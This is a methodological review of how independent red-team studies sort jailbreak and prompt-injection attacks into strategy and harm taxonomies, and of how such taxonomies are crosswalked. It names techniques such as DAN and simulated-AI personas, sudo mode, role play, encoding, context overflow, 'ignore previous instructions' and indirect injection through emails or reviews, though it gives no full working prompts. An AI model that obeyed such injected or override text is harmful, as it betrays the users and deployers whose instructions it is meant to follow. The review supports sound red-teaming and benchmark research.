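# Do independent red-team studies find the same categories? Comparing taxonomies of attack strategies and harms

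## Red-team data and how it is sorted into categories

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Computer security specialists borrowed it for simulated break-ins, and AI developers and researchers now use it for attacks on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, including unforeseen behaviour.

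People can attack a language model by typing ordinary sentences, without any programming, so people of very different backgrounds have produced large numbers of attacks. Several research groups have sorted these attacks into categories, and it is not obvious that their categories should match.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse for safety reasons, such as help with a violent crime.

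In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides a different set of rules, the instructions that the application or the user gave the model. A company that builds a product on a language model writes a system prompt, which the model receives along with each user's message. The prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about the company's shop and to keep its instructions confidential. Prompt injection can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, and models do not reliably distinguish the two. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, an email or a document that the model later reads for someone else.

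Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of injection attacks, that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap but neither contains the other. Persuading a shop's support assistant to recommend a competitor is an injection because it breaks the shop's rules, but it doesn't bypass any safety training. Tricking a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden advice is only a jailbreak, since there is no instruction to override.

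In practice, these terms are used more loosely. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that OWASP, an industry body that publishes lists of software security risks, describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, yet also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of outsiders who plant text. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. This matters when comparing taxonomies, because two groups can both report that they studied prompt injection and have collected rather different data.

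### What the data looks like

Some red-team data consists of transcripts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid online workers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. Each worker first briefly described their plan in writing. At every turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement. They gathered 38,961 attacks from 324 people, but roughly 50 people supplied about 80% of the attacks, so the dataset largely reflects the habits of a small group.

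Competitions produce a different kind of record. In HackAPrompt, a public contest held in 2023, entrants tried to defeat a series of prompts written by the organisers. An entry, as reproduced in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025), contains the organisers' prompt, the entrant's text, the model's name, its output, the target output, and a label for success or failure. The target output was almost always the same fixed phrase. The data therefore covers many attack methods but few aims, so it is a poor source of harm categories.

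For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) recorded 1,603 minutes of video interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, and asked them to demonstrate an attack live if they were willing. The interviews provide the attackers' own accounts of what they did and why they thought it would work, which the logs leave out.

Red-team data also includes collected prompts, which researchers copy from forums, websites and earlier datasets. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* mentions a 2024 study of 1,405 jailbreaks in circulation. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. A copied prompt may come with no record of who wrote it, what system it was meant for or whether it worked.

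Practitioners also build test sets deliberately, and they can choose the categories before they collect the data. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) stress that when people choose which harms to include, they also choose which harms anyone will test for.

### From a description to a category

In an invented example, a public library runs a chat assistant that is instructed not to reveal how novels end. A tester gets it to reveal an ending and later tells an interviewer, "I said we were putting on a play about a night watchman who reads last chapters aloud. I asked for the watchman's lines, and they included the ending."

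Two researchers read this account separately, and each writes short labels in the margin for whatever seems to be going on. This is open coding, which means labelling data without a list fixed in advance, so that the categories form from the material. One researcher writes *putting on a play*, *inventing a character* and *asking for lines instead of the ending*. The other writes *fiction* and *hiding the request*. Then they compare notes. *Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data*, a tutorial based on text-message polls, describes the same routine, in which at least two people read part of the material independently before the team looks for the ideas they share.

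Another tester had the assistant speak as a gossiping neighbour who cannot keep a secret, and someone else claimed to be the head librarian. The researchers compare each new account with those they have already labelled to decide which belong together. The play and the neighbour both move the request into an invented situation, so they go into one category. The supposed head librarian lied about the real world, so that account starts a new category, *false authority*.

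Grounded theory is a research method that builds concepts from data by repeated coding and comparison, rather than starting with a hypothesis to test. The names of its stages differ between schools. *How to do a grounded theory study*, a worked example from research on dentists, uses "initial", "focused" and "theoretical" coding. Inie and colleagues followed open coding with axial coding, in which researchers group the labels and work out how the groups relate (what leads people to attack, what they do, and what results), and then with selective coding, in which they decide which categories to keep. Their open coding produced 265 tags, which they admit were messy and overlapping. They clustered these into 16 groups plus a remainder. Researchers usually stop collecting data once new material no longer changes the categories, a point called saturation.

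Somewhere along the way the team writes a codebook, the list of categories, definitions and rules that coders apply to the data. According to *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*, a practical entry has a name, a definition, notes on when to use the code and when not to, and an example. The library researchers might write:

- **Name:** fictional frame.
- **Definition:** the attacker places the request inside an invented situation, in which the model narrates or plays a part.
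- **Use for:** stories, plays, games, personas.
- **Do not use for:** false claims about the real world, such as a claim to be staff.
- **Example:** the watchman and his cat.

From then on a coder who never met the tester can file the next account by the rule.

The tester's account also fits other categories, though. With equal care, the researchers could have built a category around the label *asking for lines instead of the ending* and called it *roundabout request*. The watchman would then be grouped with someone who asks for a crossword whose answers reveal the plot, and the gossiping neighbour would go in a different category.

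### One attack, several labels

*Fictional frame* and *roundabout request* both describe how the attacker proceeded, and a set of such categories is a strategy taxonomy. A harm taxonomy sorts attacks by the damage or forbidden content they aim at. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, separates the two. It classes violent crime and privacy violation as hazards and role-play and encoding as attacks, and any of the attacks can be used with any of the hazards. In the library example, the harm is a spoiled novel. If the tester had used the same play to get another reader's home address, the strategy label would stay the same and the harm label would become *privacy*.

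The division into strategy and harm is still rough. A taxonomy should sort by a single question, called its axis, though some mix several. Four axes matter most for what follows: how the attacker built the text (construction), what the attacker wants (goal), how the text reaches the model (delivery), and which weakness in the model lets the attack succeed. NIST uses two terms for the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. "Competing objectives" means that something the model does well, such as playing a role on request, conflicts with a rule it should keep. "Mismatched generalization" means that the input is so unlike anything in the safety training that the model does not refuse, although it can still make sense of the request. Both terms refer to safety training, but the library's rule can stand in for it.

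The table labels the watchman attack on all four axes, together with two variations on it.

| Axis | The play, typed into the chat | The play, planted in an online book review that the assistant reads | A plain request for the ending, typed in cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Fictional frame | Fictional frame | Encoding |
| Goal | Reveal the ending | Reveal the ending | Reveal the ending |
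| Delivery | Direct | Indirect | Direct |
| Weakness | Competing objectives | Confusion of data with instructions, plus competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |

A researcher who sorts by goal would put these attacks in one category. One who sorts by delivery would group the typed play with the cipher, and one who sorts by construction would group it with the book review. All three could publish correct lists that share no categories. However, the axes are not fully independent. Role-play tends to exploit competing objectives, and ciphers tend to exploit mismatched generalization, so a list sorted by construction and one sorted by weakness can look more alike than their definitions suggest.

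Practising red teams record several things about the same attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, members of Microsoft's red team, gives the example of a scammer who emails hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises the inbox, so that the summary contains a malicious link. The team notes the actor (the scammer), the technique (an indirect injection), the weakness (models often fail to distinguish the system's instructions from the user's data) and the impact, which depends on the link and could be stolen data or installed malware. Anyone who later wants one category per attack has to pick one of these entries and drop the rest.

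Some labels cannot be determined from the text alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document containing a line that tells the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An assistant that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but the line is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A coder who has only the line, as happens with copied prompts, cannot tell which it is.

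### Same categories, and so what?

Convergence, the appearance of matching categories in taxonomies made separately, is good evidence that a category is real only to the extent that the groups were independent and the matching was strict. Suppose two groups sort their own collections of attacks and both end up with a category for fictional frames. Fictional frames may be a real kind of attack that anyone who looked would find. But both groups may have read the same forum posts or the same earlier paper, and brought the word "role-play" with them to the data. The match may also come from the crosswalk, the table that maps one taxonomy's categories to another's, if whoever made it counted one group's *persona* as equivalent to the other's *story*. Disagreement is no easier to interpret, because two groups that used different axes would disagree even over identical attacks.

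Whether independent studies find the same categories matters in practice because the makers of benchmarks, the standard tests that score models, report their coverage by category. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant to support purchasing decisions, the release of a model or reports to regulators must state why it includes or excludes each attack and hazard, and what it leaves uncovered. Their own taxonomy has eight categories of attack, divided into seventeen finer mechanisms. Their benchmark uses twelve attacks and assigns each to one mechanism, so it covers all eight categories but at most twelve of the seventeen mechanisms. Another group's categories would give a different figure for the same twelve attacks. Chang and colleagues warn that even thousands of test prompts may exercise only a handful of distinct attack properties. If the categories follow real differences between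 attacks, an empty one points to something that nobody has tested. But a model can pass in every category and its buyers will still have learned much less than they might assume from its score if the categories mostly reflect which earlier work each group had read.

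## How the strategy taxonomies were built and which drew on one another

Most of the names researchers use for attacks on language models date from ChatGPT's first year and a half. By the spring of 2024, at least six groups had collected attacks on ChatGPT and its contemporaries and sorted them by strategy. In 2025 a seventh group, in Rome, produced a taxonomy that draws on four of the earlier six. The models these groups attacked are now obsolete, and many of the attacks stopped working within months. The categories have lasted longer, so it matters how each group built its list and which earlier lists it had read.

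### Prompts from the forums

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, categorized 78 prompts that they copied in the spring of 2023 from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks for ChatGPT. They treated each prompt as a template, without the forbidden question that a user would paste into it. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts separately and compared results, then merged and added categories and sorted the prompts again until they agreed.

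They call this open coding, but part of the scheme existed before anyone had read the data. In the first round, they used eight categories from a page on Learn Prompting, a website of guides to writing prompts.

They ended with ten patterns, such as character role play, translation and program execution, and grouped them into three types by the intention behind the prompt. In *pretending*, the attacker changes the setting of the conversation but still asks the same question. In *attention shifting*, the task changes too, so that the model is, for example, continuing a story instead of answering a question. In *privilege escalation*, the attacker tries to lift the restrictions themselves, for instance by claiming that the model is in a special mode. One prompt can show several patterns. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5, so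 the largest type barely distinguishes these prompts from one another. The smallest type combines different kinds of attack. When Damianakis and Psounis mapped the scheme onto their own classes in 2026, they put character role play in a single class but had to split attention shifting among several.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected prompts more widely. They took 448 from Jailbreak Chat, a similar site called FlowGPT, Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and dropped those that forum users had voted down. Three researchers read the prompts independently and each drafted a set of categories, which the team then discussed and merged into one codebook with five categories and ten patterns. Two coders applied it and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, a high score on a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the coders used the codebook in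 the same way, but not that its categories are good ones.

Nearly half of the prompts (218) fell into a category called virtual AI simulation, in which the attacker asks the model to imitate a less restricted AI. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which users copied and modified many times. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept all its variants, so the count of 218 partly reflects DAN's popularity.

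### Interviews with the attackers

Inie and colleagues had the earliest data, from 28 interviews held in December 2022 and January 2023, before Liu's team copied its first prompt. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each for further names. This is a sensible way to find experts, but it also finds people who read each other's posts. One participant described the scene as perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who borrowed and reworked each other's ideas. The 28 interviews should therefore count as considerably fewer than 28 independent reports.

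Two authors coded the first three interviews together. They then invited one of those interviewees to join as a coder because they valued his knowledge. The three coders split ten interviews among themselves and coded two more together, and the first author coded the remaining thirteen alone.

For the strategies, the researchers went back to 190 passages tagged "strategy" and 134 tagged "tool", noted what the approaches had in common, drew up a list of names and checked it against the passages. The result has 35 techniques under 12 strategies, in five categories:

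- **Language:** changing the code, format or style of the prompt.
- **Rhetoric:** persuading the model as one might persuade a person.
- **Possible worlds:** describing a world in which other rules hold.
- **Fictionalizing:** using a familiar genre or role.
- **Stratagems:** exploiting how the system works, for example by requesting the same answer again until a different one comes out.

The names of the techniques, the taxonomy's bottom level, are mostly the participants' own words, while the researchers invented the names of the strategies and categories. A term that a participant had picked up from a paper or a forum could therefore become the name of a technique, but was unlikely to become the name of a strategy or category.

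### Categories from linguistics

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, considered existing lists of techniques ad hoc and based the top level of their own taxonomy on linguistics. An attack is orthographic if it manipulates the script or encoding, and lexical if it depends on particular words. It is morpho-syntactic if it exploits sentence structure, as when the attacker leaves a sentence for the model to finish. It is semantic if it relies on the plain meaning of an instruction, and pragmatic if it relies on context, as in role play or pleading. They also classified attacks separately by the attacker's broad intent, which could be to leak information, produce forbidden content or degrade the system's performance.

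They argue that the five top-level categories are exhaustive as long as the attacker has no access to the model's parameters. This is plausible, since any text has spelling, words, syntax, meaning and a context. But for the same reason, almost any category from another taxonomy will fit into one of the five, so a match at this level is weak evidence that two taxonomies agree.

Rao and colleagues took their more informative sub-types from attacks already in circulation and do not claim the list is complete. The sub-types include few-shot hacking (giving the model misleading examples to imitate), instruction repetition (insisting) and cognitive hacking (inventing a situation that seems to warrant the forbidden answer). The team also collected 55 jailbreaks from Twitter, videos and an earlier paper, and combined 37 of them with ordinary inputs to make 3,700 test prompts. Their published kappa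 of 0.6 measures agreement on whether attacks succeeded, not on which category an attack belongs to.

### A contest and a game

Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, had far more data than anyone else, with over 600,000 prompts from some 2,800 participants in the HackAPrompt contest. Many of the 29 techniques in their taxonomy came from existing literature rather than the contest entries, although they call the taxonomy data-driven.

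The team reviewed the literature, listed every technique they found, removed duplicates, added attacks from the contest that nobody had described, and chose one definition for each. They name six works as sources. Two are the taxonomies of Liu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues, and a third is a paper on prompt injection by mostly the same group as Liu's taxonomy. The others are Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), an early experiment in making GPT-3 ignore its instructions, a paper by Kang and colleagues (2023) that applied ideas from computer security, and a paper by Greshake and colleagues (2023) on indirect injection.

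Schulhoff and colleagues credit fourteen individual techniques to three other papers. Six come from Rao's team, three from Kang's, and five from *Jailbroken* (2023) by Wei and colleagues, which described competing objectives and mismatched generalization as causes of jailbreaks.

The contest did contribute some attacks of its own, but its 600,000 prompts did not independently produce all 29 techniques. One was "context overflow", in which competitors padded their input with thousands of extra characters so that ChatGPT, which tended to ramble, had room for only a few words of output. GPT-4 also sorted 1,000 of the entries by technique, which gave a rough count of how common each technique was. Its labels agreed with the authors' about 75% of the time.

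Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Trust*, used nearly the opposite method. They built an online game in which each player guards an account with a prompt that should make the model grant access only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players try to get in without knowing the code. The players produced 126,808 attacks. From these the researchers selected 3,912 distinct successful ones and applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and treats each text as a mixture of them. The researchers read the resulting 41 topics, dropped those that made no sense, merged similar ones and named the rest, which left 16 strategies.

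The main attraction of this procedure is that its first step used no earlier list of attacks. However, a method that works on words finds shared wording, which can come from copying. The 16 strategies include "roleplay", with 22 attacks, and "sentient door", with 109, in which the player asks the model to play a talking door. A human coder would surely have combined the two. The door attack has its own category because it went viral among the players, so many entries used the same words.

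The counts for the 16 strategies add up to 1,839, and a single attack can count towards several, so more than half of the 3,912 attacks belong to none of them. Toyer and colleagues call the frequencies very rough.

### The Rome taxonomy

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, recruited 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each had a two-hour session to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model developed at the same university. The nine tasks included eliciting gender bias, causing a privacy violation and extracting a hidden word. The researchers collected 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and gave each one every label that applied.

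Their taxonomy openly consolidates earlier ones. It has seven families (impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning), divided into 31 second-level categories, some of which are divided further. For most families, they name the corresponding earlier categories. They based the scheme on the literature, refined it with what they saw in the students' attacks, and then used it to label those same attacks.

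The students used all seven families, from privilege escalation in 100 conversations to impersonation in 696. In another 110 conversations they simply made the request, without any technique. So categories that arose from attacks on ChatGPT, mostly in English, can also describe what Italian students did to a small Italian model. This does not show whether the Rome group would have come up with the same categories independently.

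The table sets the seven studies side by side.

| Study | Data | Unit coded | Procedure | Coders | Result | Earlier work acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28 interviews, December 2022 to January 2023 | Interview passage | Grounded theory | Three, one of them an interviewee | 5 categories, 12 strategies, 35 techniques | The 2024 revision compares itself with Liu, Rao, Yu and HackAPrompt |
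| Liu and colleagues | 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat | Prompt template | Repeated sorting, starting from eight given categories | Three | 3 types, 10 patterns | Learn Prompting |
| Rao and colleagues | Published and online attacks; 55 curated jailbreaks | Attack text | Top level from linguistics, sub-types from observation | The authors | 5 technique categories with sub-types; 3 intents | Wei, Greshake, Perez and Ribeiro, and others |
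| Schulhoff and colleagues | Literature; over 600,000 contest prompts | Technique, then prompt | Merged list plus new attacks | The authors; GPT-4 for 1,000 prompts | 29 techniques | Liu, Rao, Kang, Greshake, Wei, Perez and Ribeiro |
| Toyer and colleagues | 3,912 successful attacks from a game | Attack text | Automatic topics, then merging and naming by hand | An algorithm and the authors | 16 strategies | Related attacks and games, but no source for the categories |
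| Yu and colleagues | 448 prompts from forums and websites | Prompt | Independent drafts, then a shared codebook | Three to build it, two to apply it | 5 categories, 10 patterns | Recent and concurrent studies of jailbreak patterns |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 1,364 conversations by 48 students | Conversation | Consolidation of earlier taxonomies, refined on the data | The authors | 7 families, 31 second-level categories | Liu, Rao, Yu, Wei, Kang, HackAPrompt and others |

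### How the names travelled

The term "cognitive hacking" passed from one taxonomy to another. In cybersecurity it meant tricking a population into changing its behaviour. Rao and colleagues borrowed it for jailbreaks that rest on an invented situation. Schulhoff and colleagues adopted it from them, with credit, and reused their example. Giarrusso and colleagues then listed it as a counterpart of their impersonation family, alongside Liu's "pretending" and Kang's "virtualization". Invented situations appear in all three taxonomies, but at least two of the groups had read about the category before they used it, so the overlap doesn't amount to three independent discoveries.

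Another line of descent starts with the Learn Prompting website, which the HackAPrompt paper's reference list credits to Sander Schulhoff, the paper's lead author. Liu and colleagues reworked eight categories from that site into ten, and Schulhoff and colleagues later used Liu's taxonomy as one of the sources for the contest's list. The Rome group cites both papers and a 2025 page from Learn Prompting. The borrowing was credited and not improper, but agreement between Liu's list and the contest's list partly reflects their common origin in the website.

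Giarrusso and colleagues attribute "attention shifting" to Yu's paper, but it is one of Liu's three types and is not among Yu's categories. Yu's list does closely resemble Liu's. Both contain "text continuation" and "program execution", and Liu's "translation" and "superior model" correspond to Yu's "language translation" and "superior mode". Yu's team may have known the earlier list, or both teams may have taken the words from the prompts, some of which came from the same website. In either case, we should not count the two lists separately.

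The interview study is linked to the contest taxonomy through its participants, although its data are older than the other taxonomies and the HackAPrompt paper does not cite it. The participants whom Inie and colleagues thank by name include Ian Ribeiro, co-author of *Ignore Previous Prompt*, and Kai Greshake, lead author of the paper on indirect injection. The contest taxonomy draws on both papers. The interview taxonomy includes "ignore previous instructions" and "goal hijacking", two techniques that Perez and Ribeiro had already written about. So if both taxonomies treat telling a model to disregard its instructions as a distinct kind of attack, the category may have come from Ribeiro in both cases.

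Simon Willison is also on the list of participants. Rao and colleagues cite his 2022 blog post as one of the first uses of the term "prompt injection".

The studies also share famous prompts. DAN appears in five of the seven. Liu, Yu and Rao mention it when discussing role play and simulated AIs, the interview study treats it as a separate technique, and 22 of the Rome conversations use it. A smaller coincidence suggests that the Rao and HackAPrompt teams knew the same folklore. Rao's opening figure reproduces an attack from social media that makes a translation program say it has been "pwned", hacker slang for beaten. HackAPrompt's first challenge also used a translation program, and the phrase competitors had to extract contained the same word.

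In the 2024 revision of their paper, Inie and colleagues write that later taxonomies "only confirm and support" what they found in their early interviews. The dates partly support this, since Liu's and Rao's papers came out in May 2023, before the interview study did, so neither team can have copied its categories from it. It is less clear that Inie and colleagues worked independently of those two papers. They did the interviews before the papers came out, but they named the strategies and categories at a later stage of the analysis, when they may already have read both papers.

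### Four kinds of independence

Two studies can be independent in one respect and closely tied in another, so it helps to consider their data, coders, vocabulary and target models separately.

Two collections of attacks are independent if they share no attacks and, ideally, no attackers. Liu's and Yu's collections are not independent because both include prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Even when two collections don't overlap, the attackers in one may have copied those in the other. This is harder to check, but an experiment by Yu and colleagues is directly relevant.

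The researchers asked 92 people, half of them self-rated novices, to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. They explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, and they told participants not to communicate with one another. The experts mostly imitated known prompts, even reusing the names of the simulated AIs. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly, which never worked. Some then arrived at strategies like the known ones on their own, often by disguising the purpose of the request. The researchers found the novices' prompts more varied than the experts'. Novices also repeatedly presented the fake story as a means of protecting someone, an idea that was new to the researchers.

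This is the best evidence in any of the seven studies that people reinvent some strategies without copying, but it has weaknesses. All the participants had used ChatGPT before, and some may have seen jailbreaks in the news. Half of the novices were free to ask ChatGPT for help, and it suggested scenarios that were already in circulation. The labelling was not independent of the forums, because the research team had already built a codebook for the 448 prompts, and three of its category names reappear as codes for the participants' attempts.

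Independence of coders is the easiest kind to establish, at least on the surface, because no author appears on more than one of the seven papers. The one institutional tie is that Jonathan Stray, the second author of the interview study, belongs to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which funded Tensor Trust. That link is weaker than a shared codebook would be.

Independence of vocabulary, meaning that the coders did not have the other study's categories in mind, is the hardest kind of independence to prove. A citation shows that the authors knew an earlier list, but they may also have seen lists they did not cite. The effect of borrowed vocabulary also depends on when it was introduced. Liu and colleagues used predefined categories from the first round. In Tensor Trust, an algorithm grouped the attacks before anyone named them, so borrowed words could influence how the groups were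 merged and labeled but not the initial grouping.

Attackers keep what works, so if everyone attacks the same model, its peculiarities will show up in every collection. Liu, Yu, Rao, HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust all used GPT-3.5 Turbo or the ChatGPT of that period, and Tensor Trust used no other model during the game. One of Tensor Trust's 16 strategies relies on a peculiarity of GPT-3.5 Turbo by inserting a rare piece of text that the model could not repeat properly.

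Most strategies are probably less specific to one target than this. When Schulhoff and colleagues reran contest prompts on other models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, the attacks worked there too, though not consistently. Toyer and colleagues also found that many attacks from the game worked on other models, but their benchmark for this contained only attacks that had succeeded against at least two of three reference models, so some transfer was guaranteed. Minerva is the only target in the seven studies that is well outside this group.

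### Which pairs can be compared

The next table applies the four tests to the pairs that someone might want to compare.

| Pair | Data | Coders | Vocabulary | Target model | Fit for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues / Toyer and colleagues | Separate | Separate, with one institute in common | Neither cites the other | Overlapping | Yes, the best pair |
| Schulhoff and colleagues / Toyer and colleagues | Separate contests, perhaps some of the same players | Separate | Neither cites the other, but both cite Greshake, Wei, and Perez and Ribeiro | Overlapping | Yes |
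| Inie and colleagues / Schulhoff and colleagues | Separate | Separate | Linked through two interviewees | Overlapping | Yes, with deductions |
| Inie and colleagues / Giarrusso and colleagues | Separate | Separate | No direct citation, but inherited terms | Different | With caution |
| Liu and colleagues / Yu and colleagues | Overlapping | Separate | Near-identical names | Overlapping | No |
| Rao and colleagues / Schulhoff and colleagues | Mostly separate | Separate | Borrowed, with credit | Overlapping | No |
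| Giarrusso and colleagues / its four source taxonomies | Separate | Separate | Borrowed, with credit | Mostly different | Only as a test of fit |

The interview study and Tensor Trust make the strongest pair because they differ in almost everything that could produce a false match. The interview study relied on experts' explanations of their own work, while Tensor Trust ran an algorithm over the moves in a game. A match between them is more informative than a mismatch, because the game had a single, artificial goal, opening a pretend bank account, and a strategy from the interviews could be missing simply because it didn't help achieve that goal.

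The interview study, with 35 techniques, and the contest taxonomy, with 29, are the more detailed pair, and neither team appears to have worked from the other's categories. They still need to be compared category by category, because some categories may share a source. A match on overriding earlier instructions deserves little weight, because Ribeiro's work influenced both lists. A match on role play or invented situations may also reflect a common source, since the contest's category comes from Rao's paper, which cites DAN, and the interviewees knew DAN too. Context overflow was first identified in the contest itself, so a counterpart in the interviews would be independent evidence for that category.

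The Rome study's data are more independent than its taxonomy, because it used new students, a new language and a new target model but existing labels. The group has published the conversations, so another team could regroup the attacks without those labels, by hand or with an algorithm as in Tensor Trust. If the same seven families reappeared, that would be stronger evidence for them than any pair in the table provides.

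## How two taxonomies are matched and their agreement measured

Two groups seldom give a category the same name, definition and limits, so someone has to decide which of their categories correspond. Depending on how strict that person is, nearly all the categories in two lists of attacks can have a counterpart, or hardly any. Most of the procedure for comparing attack taxonomies comes from security standards bodies and health researchers, who have the same problem with their own lists.

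### Drawing up a crosswalk

The mapper begins by copying every category's name, definition and examples from both codebooks, word for word. Copying the definitions and examples as well as the names shows early on where a codebook has too little detail to map. When Damianakis and Psounis placed the categories of 44 earlier schemes in their own taxonomy, they noted that Liu and colleagues give no example of "logical reasoning", and that the definition of "superior model" is too vague to allow more than a closest match.

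The mapper then fixes the axis of comparison and sets aside every category that belongs to a different one. Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by how they are constructed, and 709 of the 1,488 categories they examined described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text reaches the model. Counting those 709 as disagreements would be wrong.

Matching two taxonomies also requires choosing a level of detail. NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), a guide to mapping security documents, uses as an example NIST's own catalogue of safeguards, which has 20 families, each containing many individual safeguards. Mapping to the families is quicker than mapping to individual safeguards, but usually less useful to readers. For attack taxonomies, a coarse mapping also makes matches too easy, as with Rao's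 five linguistic levels.

For each pair of categories, the mapper records one of five relations: same, broader, narrower, overlapping or none. NIST calls this set theory relationship mapping and uses names from set theory for the five relations. It uses "crosswalk" for a mapping that records only that two items are related, so a table called a crosswalk may not show how close its matches are.

The table illustrates the five relations using earlier categories and their counterparts in the taxonomy of Damianakis and Psounis. They did not record relations in this form, but the relations follow from where they placed each category.

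| Relation of the earlier category to its counterpart | Earlier category | Counterpart | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Instruction repetition (Schulhoff and colleagues) | Repetition | Both mean stating the instruction again |
| Narrower | Sudo mode (Liu and colleagues) | Persona | Persona includes special modes along with other identities |
| Broader | Pretending (Liu and colleagues) | Persona | Pretending also covers changes of situation without a new identity |
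| Overlapping | Translation (Liu and colleagues) | Language switching | A translation task need not contain foreign text, and foreign text need not come with a translation task |
| None | Political campaigning (Liu and colleagues) | None | It names a goal, not a construction |

Mappers can easily record "same" when the correct relation is "narrower" unless they check the neighbouring categories. For example, Liu's "character role play" is narrower than *persona*, although the two look like an exact match, because *persona* also includes prompts that announce a special mode, which Liu's codebook lists separately as "sudo mode".

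The mapper should also record the grounds for each relation. NIST distinguishes similar wording, similar meaning and similar results, and shows that the choice of grounds can change which relation the mapper records. Two of its own rules are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The rules only overlap if judged by wording, but they are the same in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people. For attack categories, meaning is usually the right basis, because categories with similar wording may share only a fashionable term, and judging by results would merge every technique that gets the same answer from the model.

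A second person should then repeat the mapping without seeing the first person's decisions. NIST recommends only that other experts review a sample of the mapping, to reduce individual bias. But a reviewer who sees a proposed match may accept it because it sounds reasonable, and might have accepted a different one just as readily. The two mappers can report how often they chose the same relation, then discuss the cases where they differed.

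Finally, the mapper reports the categories in each list that have no match. NIST advises against exhaustive mapping in most cases, since its readers mainly want to be pointed to the most relevant passage, but a crosswalk meant to test convergence has to include unmatched categories because they are the evidence against it. If eight of the ten categories in a short list each match a different category in a list of thirty, then 80% of the short list has a counterpart, but only 27% of the long one does. A paper that reported only one of these figures would mislead its readers.

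W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a web standard for linking thesauri and similar vocabularies, allows crosswalks to be joined end to end only where the matches are exact. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. Close matches can't be chained this way, because small differences add up from one link to the next. Liu's "pretending" and Kang's "virtualization" are both counterparts of the Rome taxonomy's impersonation family, but they need not match each other, since each may correspond to a different part of the family. The same caution applies whenever many taxonomies are compared through one central scheme.

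### Agreement, partial agreement, silence and dissonance

A crosswalk describes how definitions relate. Health researchers often use a triangulation protocol to check whether two studies support each other. Farmer and colleagues (2006) developed it in *Developing and Implementing a Triangulation Protocol for Qualitative Health Research* while combining interviews with documents. Researchers using it list the findings of both studies side by side in a table and give each row one of four verdicts.

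*Protocol for a process evaluation*, the plan for a study of how doctors prescribe to older people, defines the verdicts by two comparisons. One is between the meaning and prominence of a theme in each set of results, and the other is between the specific examples. Carried over to attack taxonomies, the verdicts are:

- **Agreement:** both taxonomies have the category, with the same meaning and the same kinds of example.
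- **Partial agreement:** either the meaning or the examples match, but not both.
- **Silence:** one taxonomy has the category and the other has nothing on the subject.
- **Dissonance:** both taxonomies cover the subject and contradict each other.

*Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain and colleagues, 2010) describes a triangulation method that, unlike others, records silence, where a finding appears in one data set but not another. O'Cathain and colleagues point out that some silences are to be expected, because different methods are good at finding different things, but that a surprising silence may be worth investigating. This distinction is useful when comparing attacks. A game with a single goal, such as Tensor Trust, will have many expected silences, but it would be more surprising if a large, varied collection of jailbreaks contained no role play.

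Dissonance between lists is rare because a list of categories makes few claims that another list could contradict. It appears mostly in the rules for difficult cases. For example, one codebook might explicitly exclude the false head librarian in the library example from *fictional frame*, while another might explicitly count that attack as role play because the tester is playing a part. The two teams have then reached opposite conclusions about the same case, so loosening the crosswalk will not resolve the difference.

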